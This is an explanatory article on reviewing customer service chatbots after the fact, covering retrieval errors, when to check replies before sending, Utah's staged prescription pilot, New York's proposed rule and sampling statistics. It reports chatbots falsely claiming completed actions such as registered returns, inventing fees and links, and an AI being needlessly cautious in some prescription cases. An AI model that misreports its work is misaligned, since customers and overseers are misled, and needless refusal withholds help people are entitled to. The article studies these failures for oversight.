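# Human review of customer service chatbots after the fact: sampling conversations, finding errors, fixing the system and telling customers

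## How customer service chatbots answer, how they go wrong, and why no one can read every reply first

A customer service chatbot is a program that answers customers' questions in ordinary language, in a chat window on a website or in an app. Older chatbots matched each message to a reply that staff had written in advance. Newer ones write a new reply to each message using a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to generate likely continuations of the text it receives. Retailers, banks, airlines and governments use them. The UK government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, handled more than 15,000 questions from 7,800 people in the weeks after its quiet release in March 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

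Since a chatbot's reply does not exist until the customer asks, staff cannot proofread it as they would a help page. A person can either approve or edit the reply before the customer sees it (review before sending) or read the conversation after the customer has received the answer (review after the fact, or post-hoc review). At high volume, most review has to happen after the fact.

### One question, from message to reply

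A hypothetical retailer's chatbot holds 300,000 conversations a month. A customer who has bought and opened in-ear headphones and a phone case asks, "Can I return an opened item?" The retailer accepts returns of opened goods within 14 days of delivery, except in-ear headphones, which it refuses for hygiene reasons. The customer means the headphones, so the right answer is no.

The program screens the message before it searches for anything. *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes pattern-matching rules that reject any message containing an email address, phone number or card number, and a language model that sorts the remaining messages by type so that a greeting does not trigger a search. A chatbot can already go wrong at this stage, because "an opened item" fits two purchases, and if the chatbot does not ask which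 one the customer means, it may answer about the wrong one. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the team added clarifying questions after a pilot in which some users' questions were so ambiguous that they got no answer.

The next step, retrieval, searches the knowledge base (the policies, help articles and records the chatbot is meant to answer from) and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Software has already cut every article into short passages and turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It turns the customer's question into numbers in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. GOV.UK Chat's index held roughly 700,000 passages from about 100,000 pages when DSIT published its record in October 2025. Engineers call the whole design retrieval-augmented generation, or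 RAG.

Two faults can enter at this point. If the retailer added the headphone exclusion last month but nobody withdrew the old article, which allows the return of any opened item, the search can work correctly and still deliver an outdated rule. Or the knowledge base is in order but the search returns the wrong passage, such as the one on faulty goods, which shares most of its words with the right one. How the software splits articles into passages also matters. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", so the search ranked it too low. A returns article has the same weakness if its exclusions are in a separate passage that never repeats the words "opened item".

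The model now drafts a reply from the passages, the conversation so far and a set of standing instructions, which normally include an order to use nothing but the passages. The instruction makes obedience likelier without guaranteeing it. The model may produce an invented rule: yes, you can return the headphones, less a 15% restocking fee. Plenty of shops charge such a fee, which is exactly why the sentence is a plausible continuation, but this shop does not. (A wrong statement about refunds on bereavement fares cost Air Canada the case of Moffatt v. Air Canada.)

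A chatbot's designers, as well as its underlying model, affect how often it makes things up. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) traces most of the risk in commercial retrieval chatbots to whether the product is set to answer or decline when the retrieved passages contain too little information. In 54 trials with weak retrieval, Google's Gemini answered 53 times, OpenAI's system 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times. A retailer that chooses a cautious chatbot will get fewer made-up rules, but more customers will leave without an answer.

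The policy alone isn't enough to answer some questions. To find out what the customer bought and when it arrived, the model generates a request for an order lookup, known as a tool call. Ordinary software runs the lookup and adds the record to the model's input. The record here has two lines, one for the phone case and one for the headphones. If the model uses the wrong line, the customer gets a confident yes that applies to the phone case, not the headphones.

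Chatbots find it hard to combine policies with customer records. For *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built a simulated bank with 698 documents and 97 customer service tasks. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the policy for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. The best model completed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when the researchers gave models the right documents so that they didn't have to search for them, the best score was under 40%. Models have improved since, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists a top score of 51.3%. These tasks need nine or ten tool calls on average, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a chatbot gets a simple question about returns wrong.

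Before the reply goes out, it passes through a guardrail, an automatic check that can block or replace it. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes one guardrail that blocks inappropriate questions and another that checks the finished answer. The answer check is itself a language model, which assesses the draft's tone, language and quality, and whether it strays into giving advice. A guardrail like this can stop an insult or a leaked phone number, but it can't detect that the returns article went out of date last month. It can also block a correct refusal because the wording seems curt.

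Replies can also contain two kinds of error that don't come from a faulty document. The first is leaving out an exception. A chatbot might say, "You can return opened items within 14 days of delivery," which matches the policy's wording but omits an exception that covers headphones, so the customer posts back a pair that the warehouse will reject. The second is claiming to have done something the chatbot cannot do. For example, a chatbot that can look up orders but has no tool for opening a return might say, "I've registered your return and a courier will collect it tomorrow."

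Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this last error false success and measures how often it happens in customer service simulations, where a database shows what the chatbot did. In 47% of the failed retail tasks, or about one in ten of all the retail conversations, the closing message claimed a completed action that had not taken place. This share of failures ranged from 13% to 79% depending on the model, and it dropped to 3% in a telecoms simulation where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani does not claim that the checking caused the drop, since there was only one such setting. But the drop fits with the problem in practice, which is that a satisfied customer has no reason to complain until the courier fails to turn up.

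### Grounded answers, correct answers and hallucinations

An answer is grounded if the documents or data given to the chatbot support it, and correct if it is true and fits the customer's case. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that a claim can be true without any support in the sources, and that a claim can follow a source faithfully when the source is wrong. A reply based on the retailer's outdated article is grounded but wrong. If the model ignores the article and happens to reproduce the right rule from its training, the reply is ungrounded and correct only by luck.

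Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *AskALCF*, measure the distinction in their chatbot, which supports users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. They test each claim in an answer twice, first against the passages that the model received and then against new evidence that they retrieve for that claim. A claim that fails the first test and passes the second was correct but not supported by the passages. If a retailer used this method and took the new evidence from the same knowledge base, a claim based on an outdated article would pass both tests.

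Grounding also doesn't guarantee completeness. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) notes that an answer can rest entirely on source material and still leave out required items. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, replayed 100 past support interactions and used a language model to score the answers. It found unsupported claims in fewer than 0.1% of answers, but only 87.8% addressed everything the customer had asked. In the accuracy reviews of GOV.UK Chat, too, "inaccurate" answers often dealt with only some aspects of the question.

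Only some of these errors are hallucinations, though most people use that word whenever a chatbot is wrong. A hallucination is a plausible statement by the model that its sources or the facts do not support. The invented restocking fee and the imaginary courier both qualify, but the omitted exception does not, because that reply contains no false statement. Whether the answer based on the outdated article qualifies depends on the definition. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the government's guidance for users, defines hallucination as confidently providing false information, which would include a faithful summary of an obsolete page. Wang and colleagues count only claims that they cannot trace to the retrieved articles, which would exclude it.

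This makes published hallucination rates hard to compare. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, report a field test of a deployed Korean financial chatbot in which human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers as errors. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224, about half, as hallucinations. The flagged errors also included outdated reference documents, answers that needed trimming and poor handling of attempts to manipulate the chatbot. The 224 include 11 cases in which the chatbot wrongly refused to answer. Invented details in the narrow sense account for 73, or 17% of the 434 answers inspected. Leung and colleagues, who used a test set instead of live customers and excluded faults in the source documents, classed 34 of 832 errors as fabricated content. Their classifier agreed with human annotators only 58% of the time on which stage caused an error, so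 the exact count is unreliable, but errors of retrieval and misreading far outnumbered inventions.

It is more useful to look for material errors, which are wrong or missing statements that could change what a customer does, pays or receives. A company that looked only for hallucinations would miss much of what hurts its customers. The outdated article, the wrong passage, the invented fee, the misread order, the missing exception and the imaginary courier all count as material errors, but a wrong store anniversary date does not.

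### The reading load and the wait

Suppose that 2% of the retailer's 300,000 monthly conversations, or 6,000, contain a material error. About 30,000 conversations concern high-stakes topics (returns, refunds, fees and cancellations), and 8% of these, or 2,400, contain an error. The remaining 3,600 errors are in the other 270,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.3%. High-stakes topics therefore account for 10% of the conversations but 40% of the errors. The retailer does not know these error figures and sees only conversations that mostly look fine.

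Approving every reply before it is sent would take about 75 full-time staff. At four replies per conversation, the chatbot sends 1.2 million replies a month. Reading each one for 30 seconds would take 10,000 hours, and each reviewer can do 133 hours of actual reading a month. Thirty seconds is also optimistic, since it leaves little time to open the order record or look up the current policy. Even if the reviewers caught every error, they would spend an hour and forty minutes for each faulty conversation.

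The retailer can review 1,000 conversations a month after the fact. Each takes six minutes, enough to read the whole exchange alongside the order and the policy. That adds up to 100 hours, less than one person works in a month, but it covers only one conversation in 300.

Labour cost alone does not quite rule out checking every reply first. If human agents needed six minutes to handle each conversation, the retailer would be paying for 30,000 hours, and 75 reviewers would still cost much less than that. But the reviewers would slow the replies down, and speed is a large part of why companies and governments want chatbots. The UK government's announcement *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* promotes GOV.UK Chat as a way to get information in seconds, at any hour, instead of waiting on hold.

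Retrieval chatbots already take several seconds to answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* measured median response times of 7 to 12 seconds for three commercial systems, against 3 seconds for a model without retrieval. GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average in its pilots. The Government Digital Service found that users accepted this wait and that the chatbot still saved them time, but satisfaction rose when it simulated faster answers in a study that asked 144 participants for feedback on four speeds.

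A 30-second human check of each reply would raise that average to about 41 seconds, nearly four times as long. The pilot results do not show how users would react to a wait that long, though they give some reason to expect a bad reaction. The average would stay at 41 seconds only if a reviewer were always free as soon as a draft appeared. The retailer's chatbot produces about 28 replies a minute on average, enough to keep 14 people reading around the clock. Customers write in bursts, so drafts would queue at busy times and the wait would grow.

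Even automatic checks can conflict with the need for fast replies. The Government Digital Service is considering streaming, which shows the beginning of an answer while the model is still generating the rest. Users liked streaming in tests, but the team would have to redesign some of the guardrails to use it.

Customers are the only people who see every reply, and some operators openly rely on this. Under the heading "Human review", DSIT describes users checking the answer against the linked GOV.UK pages. Links are useful, but they are a weak safeguard on their own. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that some users in an early trial dismissed the risk of inaccuracy because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A shopper who asks a retailer's chatbot about the retailer's returns policy has much the same reason not to check the answer.

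The retailer has 100 hours a month for several tasks that depend on one another. It has to choose the few answers that a person should still check before sending, and draw a sample of the other conversations to read. Reviewers judge whether the answers in the sample were wrong, and automated checks search for errors in the conversations that nobody reads. Staff then estimate the total number of errors, fix the causes and notify the customers who were misled. Someone also has to check that the oversight works.

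## Choosing which answers a person checks before sending and which afterwards

The retailer can have a person check the chatbot's replies to some types of request before they go out, and read a sample of the rest later. A wrong answer about whether a swollen battery is safe to charge could do a customer far more harm than a wrong answer about where a parcel is.

### Five questions about each type of request

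Whether an error can be undone matters most. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer to post back opened headphones, the retailer can pay the postage or accept the return anyway, because companies can usually waive their own rules. If the chatbot gives the wrong deadline for a manufacturer's warranty claim, the retailer may have no way to reopen the claim, because it can't waive another company's rules. If a wrong answer leads to a battery fire, the harm can't be undone at all.

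Checking an answer before sending it is worth the money if p × s × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, s is the reviewer's sensitivity (the share of wrong answers that the reviewer flags), L is the part of the loss that the retailer could not make good later, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a reviewer costs £20 an hour, takes six minutes per conversation and flags three-quarters of the wrong answers. On high-stakes topics, where 8% of conversations contain an error, each £2 check stops 0.06 errors on average, so checking first is worthwhile only if an error does more than £33 of lasting damage. On other topics, where the error rate is 1.3%, the threshold is about £200. A customer who posts back the headphones loses perhaps £4, which the retailer can repay, so that answer isn't worth checking first. The calculation leaves out the delay to every other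 customer, which would raise both thresholds. It is also little help with injuries, because nobody has a good estimate of how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

Customers differ in how long they can wait for an answer. Someone choosing between two kettles may leave within a minute, while someone who has asked for a refund expects the money to take days and will hardly notice two more hours. Sometimes a delay harms the customer, as when they want to cancel an order that ships at five o'clock.

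How many conversations the retailer can afford to check depends on their volume. Spending six minutes on each of the 30,000 high-stakes conversations would take 3,000 hours a month, or about 23 full-time staff. If only 400 of them involve a refund above £200, a person can approve those in about five hours a week.

Finally, some errors come to light without any review. A customer wrongly told that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday will write again on Wednesday. Wrong refusals are much less likely to surface, because a customer who reads that a faulty kettle can't be returned may simply keep it. Complaints won't reveal errors like that, so someone has to look for them, either by checking answers before they are sent or by reviewing a larger sample afterwards.

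### What each arrangement costs

The most cautious arrangement is to have the model draft replies and a human agent edit and send them. This saves the agent typing, but the agent still has to read the question, open the order and check the policy, and the customer still has to wait for an agent to be free. The main danger is that agents under pressure approve drafts without reading them carefully.

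A draft Utah law on clinical AI, posted on 24 November 2026, offers a useful test of whether a person's approval is real. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft lists five practices that do not count as meaningful review. In one, the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it. In another, the clinician has too heavy a workload, or too little time or information, to judge each output properly. A customer service agent who had 30 seconds per draft and couldn't see the order would fail the test for this second reason.

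A company can spend less by having a person approve only actions, such as refunds above a set amount. Ordinary software can enforce the limit by blocking the payment until someone approves it, whatever the model writes. But nobody checks the chatbot's wording, so it may make the false success error again by telling the customer that the money is on its way while the request is still in a queue. Using a fixed sentence at that point, such as "A colleague will decide by tomorrow", removes this risk.

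The chatbot can also hand the conversation over to a person when the topic is on a list, when it lacks the information to answer, or when the customer asks. The list is easy to enforce. Relying on the model to recognise that it lacks information is much less safe, because it can invent a restocking fee without detecting that anything is missing. Handing over also helps the customer only if an agent is available.

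Fixed text is a reply that staff wrote and checked in advance, sent in place of the model's own wording. The review site Yelp uses it for cancellations and questions about reviews because of the financial and legal risk. Yelp's chatbot first uses a language model to sort each query into one of five workflows. For billing questions, it shows the customer's current details, and for refund questions, it directs the customer to a request form. For general questions, it generates an answer based on about 370 support articles, and Yelp's system automatically checks the answer's safety, length and links before sending it. Yelp added the link check because the model often invented web addresses, and the system now allows only links that appear in the retrieved articles.

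Fixed text has drawbacks as well. Yelp's old chatbot relied on menus and set phrases, and in a controlled comparison the new one resolved twice as many queries. A company that used fixed text everywhere would therefore lose much of the benefit. A fixed reply also can't take account of the customer's order, and it protects only customers whose messages the sorting step sends to it. If an oddly worded cancellation request is sorted with the general questions, the customer still gets a generated answer.

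Customers who write an email expect to wait hours for an answer, so a person can approve the draft without the customer noticing the delay. The labour costs the same as in chat, but drafts can queue overnight, so the company needs no reviewers on standby. Email review suits complaints and disputed charges, which tend to be long, few and expensive to get wrong. It works less well for customers moved from chat to email against their wishes, since they chose chat for its speed.

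Reading only a sample of conversations after the fact costs a company the least and makes no customer wait, but most wrong answers reach customers and go uncorrected. Staged release is a compromise between this and checking every answer before sending it. Reviewers check every answer at launch, then fewer as evidence builds up that the chatbot is reliable.

### Staged release in Utah's prescription pilot

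Utah is trying staged release on a riskier task than customer service. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The system may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug.

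The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out when doctors review prescription renewals. The parties signed it in October 2025, although its title calls it a draft. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the first threshold as 250 renewals in each class of drug, but the agreement counts patients.

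Counting by class would make the test much stricter. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, the first phase averages 1.3 patients per drug, so it can reveal very little about most of them. It is also too small to catch rare errors reliably. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 22% chance of turning up among the first 250 patients and a 63% chance among the next 1,000.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the system must show consistent safety in each phase before the next begins, so reaching 250 patients is not supposed to be enough. The agreement names the measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing score. A retailer that copies the scheme would do better to set one before launch, when nobody has results to defend.

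TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the pilot's first five months. The AI proposed a renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The doctors agreed with 91% of the proposals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the rest. They judged the AI overcautious in 31% of the cases it passed on. Across all cases, the AI was therefore too ready to renew in about 6% and too cautious in about 9%.

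Utah's AI policy office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. A retailer might be less willing to accept it. If its chatbot needlessly handed 9% of conversations to agents, they would have to handle an extra 27,000 a month. At six minutes each, that would take about 20 full-time staff.

The agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the doctors judged each case from the information the AI had gathered and could easily miss a symptom it had failed to ask about. They also worked for Doctronic, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, though the state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious incidents and rates the disagreements between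 the AI and the doctors as minor-to-moderate risk or lower.

All these results come from the first phase, in which a doctor approved every renewal, so they can't show whether it is safe to read only a sample. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a doctor was still reviewing every decision, which will no longer be true in the second phase.

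Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget, also warns that after an institution has accepted an AI system, the vendor may change it significantly without the same scrutiny. The results that justified lighter review of a chatbot came from a particular model and returns policy, so after a large change the retailer should go back to reading every answer on the topics affected.

It could also use the scheme for a new type of request, such as exchanges. Reading the first 250 conversations would take 25 hours, and reading the next 1,000 would take 100 hours, which is all the reading time it has in a month. But it couldn't apply even Utah's lightest phase to the whole chatbot, because 5–10% of 300,000 conversations is 15 to 30 times what its reviewers can read.

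### The retailer's choices

The table applies the five questions to the retailer's 300,000 monthly conversations. Returns, refunds, fees and cancellations make up the 30,000 high-stakes ones.

| Type of request | Conversations a month | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Product safety, such as a swollen battery | 300 | Fixed warning at once, then hand-over to a person | An injury can't be undone, and there are few requests |
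| Refund above £200 | 400 | Chatbot collects the details; a person approves the payment | A wrong payment is hard to recover, and the customer can wait |
| Smaller refund | 8,600 | Software applies the limits; reviewers read a larger sample afterwards | The retailer can correct the amount, but a customer may not notice a shortfall |
| Cancellation | 4,000 | Fixed text and a button that carries out the cancellation | The customer may have little time, and most need the same answer |
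| Fees | 3,000 | Fixed text, with amounts from the price list | There are few possible answers, so staff can check them all in advance |
| Returns | 14,000 | Generated reply; reviewers read a larger sample afterwards | The answer depends on the item, wrong refusals stay hidden, and the retailer can make good most losses |
| Order tracking | 150,000 | Generated reply; reviewers read a small sample afterwards | The customer finds out when the parcel does or doesn't arrive |
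| Everything else | 119,700 | Generated reply; reviewers read a small sample afterwards | Most errors cost little, and there are too many replies to check first |

Checking the safety cases takes about 30 hours a month at six minutes each, and checking the large refunds takes about 20 hours at three minutes each. The retailer gives both jobs to its customer service agents, who deal with such cases anyway, so its reviewers keep their 100 hours for reading conversations afterwards.

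Some of these choices are debatable. A retailer that sells mostly furniture might set the refund limit at £1,000, because nearly every order would exceed £200. Returns are the hardest case. They produce many errors, some of which stay hidden, and both facts favour checking answers before they are sent, but checking all 14,000 conversations at six minutes each would take 1,400 hours.

More than 97% of conversations still get a generated reply that nobody has read. Under these arrangements, 8% of the high-stakes conversations contain a material error. Most of these errors are in generated replies, but the chatbot also sends some customers the wrong fixed text, and agents approve some refunds they should refuse.

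### Rules on reaching a person

Regulation may limit the retailer's freedom to decide when customers can reach a person. On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service, which the city's administration describes as the first of its kind in the United States. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that businesses would have to offer customers the option of talking to a person. Their automated systems would also have to help customers within a reasonable time, without repeatedly sending them through the same menus or giving irrelevant or incorrect answers.

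New York City's proposed rule would cover any company doing business there, wherever it is based, if technology handles all or substantially all of the communication. Fines would start at $525 for a first violation and rise to $3,500 for the third and each later one. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* adds that companies would have to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a human representative. If the chatbot can't do what the customer asks, the company would have to connect them to a person quickly, according to Gold's *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (2026).

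*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, from Chatbots Behaving Badly, explains that if a company lacked one of the specified routes to a person, its practice would be presumed deceptive, though the company could try to rebut this. Companies would also have to count the interactions they resolved without a transfer and those with customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count would make it harder to call a conversation a success merely because the customer never reached an agent.

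The rule is still a proposal. The city kept the comment period open until December, according to its announcement in Newsroom America, *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). Elsewhere, legislators in 37 states have introduced more than 120 chatbot bills. The state laws passed so far mostly concern disclosure and safety, particularly for children, and Sundaram found few if any that focus on customer service.

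Utah's pilot similarly lets patients ask for a doctor's review at any point, and the agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the interface to present that option clearly. Pharmacists can also refer any renewal to a doctor.

A right to reach a person mainly helps customers who can tell that the chatbot has failed them. The customer who reads a confident, wrong answer about headphones has no reason to ask for a person. A transfer also doesn't guarantee a solution. Chatbots Behaving Badly observes that the proposed New York logs would show whether a customer reached a person or only joined a queue, but not whether that person fixed the problem.

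### The first customer who gets a wrong answer

Review after the fact comes too late for the first customer an error misleads. Doctors have made this objection to Utah's plans. The American College of Physicians opposes AI prescription renewals without "contemporaneous physician review", partly because a refill request can give a doctor a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. A doctor who reads the case a month later may notice this too late to help.

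Utah's draft law would similarly count review as meaningful only if a licensed provider assesses the specific output before it reaches the patient. Nonalgorithmic reports that neither checking a sample nor checking afterwards would qualify, so the second and third phases of Doctronic's pilot would not count. The draft would allow systems without such review only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one Doctronic has. The state can also reduce the danger by limiting the task. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes a separate one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes without direct human oversight, but only for mild-to-moderate acne.

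A person should check an answer before it is sent if a mistake could put someone in danger or cause a permanent loss. For the retailer, this includes answers about a swollen battery, a child who has swallowed a magnet from a toy, or a warranty deadline set by another company. If no one is available, the chatbot should give a fixed warning or decline to answer.

Even then, checking first has limits. A reviewer who consults the same outdated article as the chatbot will approve the same wrong answer for every customer who asks. Checking also causes delay. In its proposal, which forms part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement, Doctronic argues that slow renewals lead patients to miss their medication, and notes that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Doctronic has an obvious interest in that argument,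 but it is right that waiting for a doctor can do harm.

Most retail errors lose customers money or time, and a later refund and apology can put much of that right, but only if the retailer finds the customers affected. If reviewers read one conversation in 300 at random, an outdated returns article will mislead about 300 customers, on average, before reviewers read one of their conversations. At 20 such customers a day, that takes about 15 days. The retailer can then find the others by searching past conversations, but some will already have paid the postage, missed a deadline or thrown away the packaging. How long the error goes unnoticed depends heavily on which conversations the reviewers read.

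## Drawing the sample of conversations to read

The retailer's reviewers have 100 hours, enough to read 1,000 of the month's 300,000 conversations. If they draw the conversations at random, so that each has a known chance of selection, they can estimate how many of the unread ones contain an error. They also want to catch a new fault before it misleads many customers, so they have reason to read more of the conversations where faults do the most harm. The more time they spend on those, the less they have for the random sample.

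### The unit and the list

Reviewers first have to decide whether to count statements, replies or whole conversations, because the error rate depends on the unit. For example, if there are four replies per conversation and each of the 6,000 faulty conversations contains one wrong reply, 2% of conversations contain an error but only 0.5% of replies are wrong.

Statements are the natural unit for checking whether the knowledge base supports each claim. Replies are quick to read, but a reviewer needs the order record and the customer's earlier messages to tell whether "Yes, you can return it" is right. Some teams use more than one unit. In the web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, staff scored 419 conversations and 1,084 pairs of questions and answers, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*.

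Replies in the same conversation tend to go wrong together, because one misread order can spoil all of them. A sample of 4,000 replies from 1,000 conversations therefore carries less information than 4,000 replies drawn separately. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models in which the questions came in related groups. With small samples, the usual error bars contained the true score less often than they should have, even after the standard correction for grouping.

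The retailer avoids the problem by marking each conversation once, as "wrong" if any reply contains a material error. It also needs a rule for when a conversation ends, such as 24 hours without a message. Otherwise a customer who comes back after lunch counts twice.

The next step is to list every conversation that reviewers could draw, which statisticians call the sampling frame. It should include chats that the customer abandoned, chats that an agent took over, chats in which a guardrail blocked a reply, and chats that ended in fixed text. The chatbot's answer before a hand-over still belongs in the count, even if the agent then put things right. Kaizo's *QA for AI handled conversations*, a guide from a company that sells quality-review software, warns that review queues tend to exclude chats that a bot closed alone and the customer never rated, which are usually the largest group.

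Leaving out a group of conversations can badly distort the result. Suppose customers abandon 45,000 of the retailer's conversations and 4% of those contain an error, perhaps because a wrong refusal sent the customer away. A frame that excluded them would put the error rate at about 1.6% instead of 2% and miss 1,800 errors.

Users of review software can easily filter out conversations that contain errors by mistake. Google Cloud's *Sampling rules* describes a tool that draws a set number or percentage of the conversations matching the user's filters every 24 hours, 7 days, 30 days or 90 days. The filters include sentiment, quality score and number of turns. A manager who sets a minimum of three turns to avoid trivial chats also excludes every customer who asked one question, got a wrong answer and left.

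Some exclusions are reasonable if the operator states them. For example, YouTube publishes an estimate of the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, and explains that the figure leaves out livestreams and spam.

### Drawing at random

Software can draw the sample by giving each conversation a random number between 0 and 1 when it closes and sending it to the reviewers if the number is below 1/300. This yields about 1,000 conversations a month, usually between 940 and 1,060, and spreads the reading evenly over time. Reading the first 33 conversations each morning would also yield about 1,000 a month, but mostly from people who shop at night.

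Reviewers then have to read every conversation they have drawn. If they swap a long, confusing conversation for a short one, they remove the kind of case in which a chatbot is likely to make mistakes. Sometimes reviewers can't finish the sample, as happened with YouTube's sampled videos in early 2020, when the pandemic cut the company's reviewing capacity. YouTube warns that data from that period may not be representative.

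### What 1,000 conversations can show

Suppose reviewers find 20 errors in a simple random sample of 1,000 conversations, each of which had the same chance of being selected. The best estimate for all 300,000 is 2%, but another draw might have produced 14 errors or 27. The retailer can report this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If it repeated the draw many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

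The textbook formula, where p is the share of errors in the sample and n is the number of conversations read, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here it gives 1.1% to 2.9%. The part after the ± sign is the margin of error, in this case 0.87 percentage points.

The formula works poorly when errors are rare. It calculates the spread from the observed error rate, so a sample that happens to contain too few errors gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. If the sample contains no errors, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the chatbot never makes them. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that a large sample doesn't reliably fix this. When the true rate is 0.5%, the 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 observations but 79.2% of the time with 592. That share rises again as the sample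 grows, then drops to 85.2% at 954.

The Wilson interval is much safer. It includes every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, and takes the spread from that rate instead of the observed one. With x errors in n conversations, and p = x/n as before, the 95% version is:

(x + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96√n/(n + 3.84) × √(p(1 − p) + 0.96/n)

For 20 errors in 1,000, this gives about 1.3% to 3.1%, or between 3,900 and 9,200 faulty conversations a month. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian equivalent for tests of language models. For samples above 40, Brown and colleagues prefer a simpler approximation. At the 95% level, it amounts to adding two errors and two correct answers to the results and then using the textbook formula. In this example it gives the same interval to one decimal place.

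An interval of 1.3% to 3.1% is enough to show that the chatbot misleads thousands of customers a month, but too wide to show that it has improved since last month, unless the improvement is large. Halving the margin would take 4,000 conversations and 400 hours, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Pooling three months of samples would cut it to 0.5 points with no extra reading, provided that the chatbot stayed much the same throughout.

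If reviewers find no errors in a sample of n conversations, they can use the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of the error rate at 3/n. If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So an error-free sample of 1,000 would still be compatible with an error rate of 0.3%, or 900 faulty conversations a month.

The rule is common in drug safety, where a trial may find no cases of a side effect that the drug does cause. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises using it only for samples above 30, and asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. The retailer's random sample would contain about ten conversations about fees, and finding no errors in ten is compatible with a true error rate as high as 26%. And if reviewers can't recognise an outdated returns rule, they could read 10,000 conversations and still find nothing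 wrong. YouTube acknowledges that its published intervals don't allow for reviewers' mistakes.

### Faults that a random sample will probably miss

A sample can give a fair estimate of the overall error rate and still contain no examples of a particular fault. Suppose the chatbot miscalculates refunds when a customer paid partly by gift card and returns one item from a bundle, which happens in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. About 30 customers a month lose money. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one of theirs. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 conversations, which would take two and a half years at 1,000 a month. After a year, there would still be a 30% chance that they had not read one example.

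Random sampling is therefore a poor way to search for rare faults, however harmful they are. Complaints and automated checks can point reviewers to some of them. The retailer can also read more of the conversations where a fault would matter most.

### Reading more of the high-stakes conversations

In stratified sampling, the retailer divides the conversations into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. Here the strata are the 30,000 high-stakes conversations and the remaining 270,000. A simple random sample would include about 100 high-stakes conversations. If the true error rate in that stratum were 8%, the margin of error would be 5.3 percentage points, too wide to tell mediocre performance from terrible performance.

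Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall estimate by setting the number of readings in each stratum in proportion to N × S, where N is the number of conversations in the stratum and S = √(p(1 − p)) measures how much the marks vary. For the high-stakes stratum, N × S is 30,000 × 0.271, or about 8,140. For the rest it is 270,000 × 0.115, or about 30,970. The high-stakes stratum therefore gets 8,140/39,110 of the 1,000 readings, or 208.

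That is twice as many as a proportional split, but it barely improves the overall estimate. An even split makes the overall estimate slightly worse but the high-stakes estimate much better.
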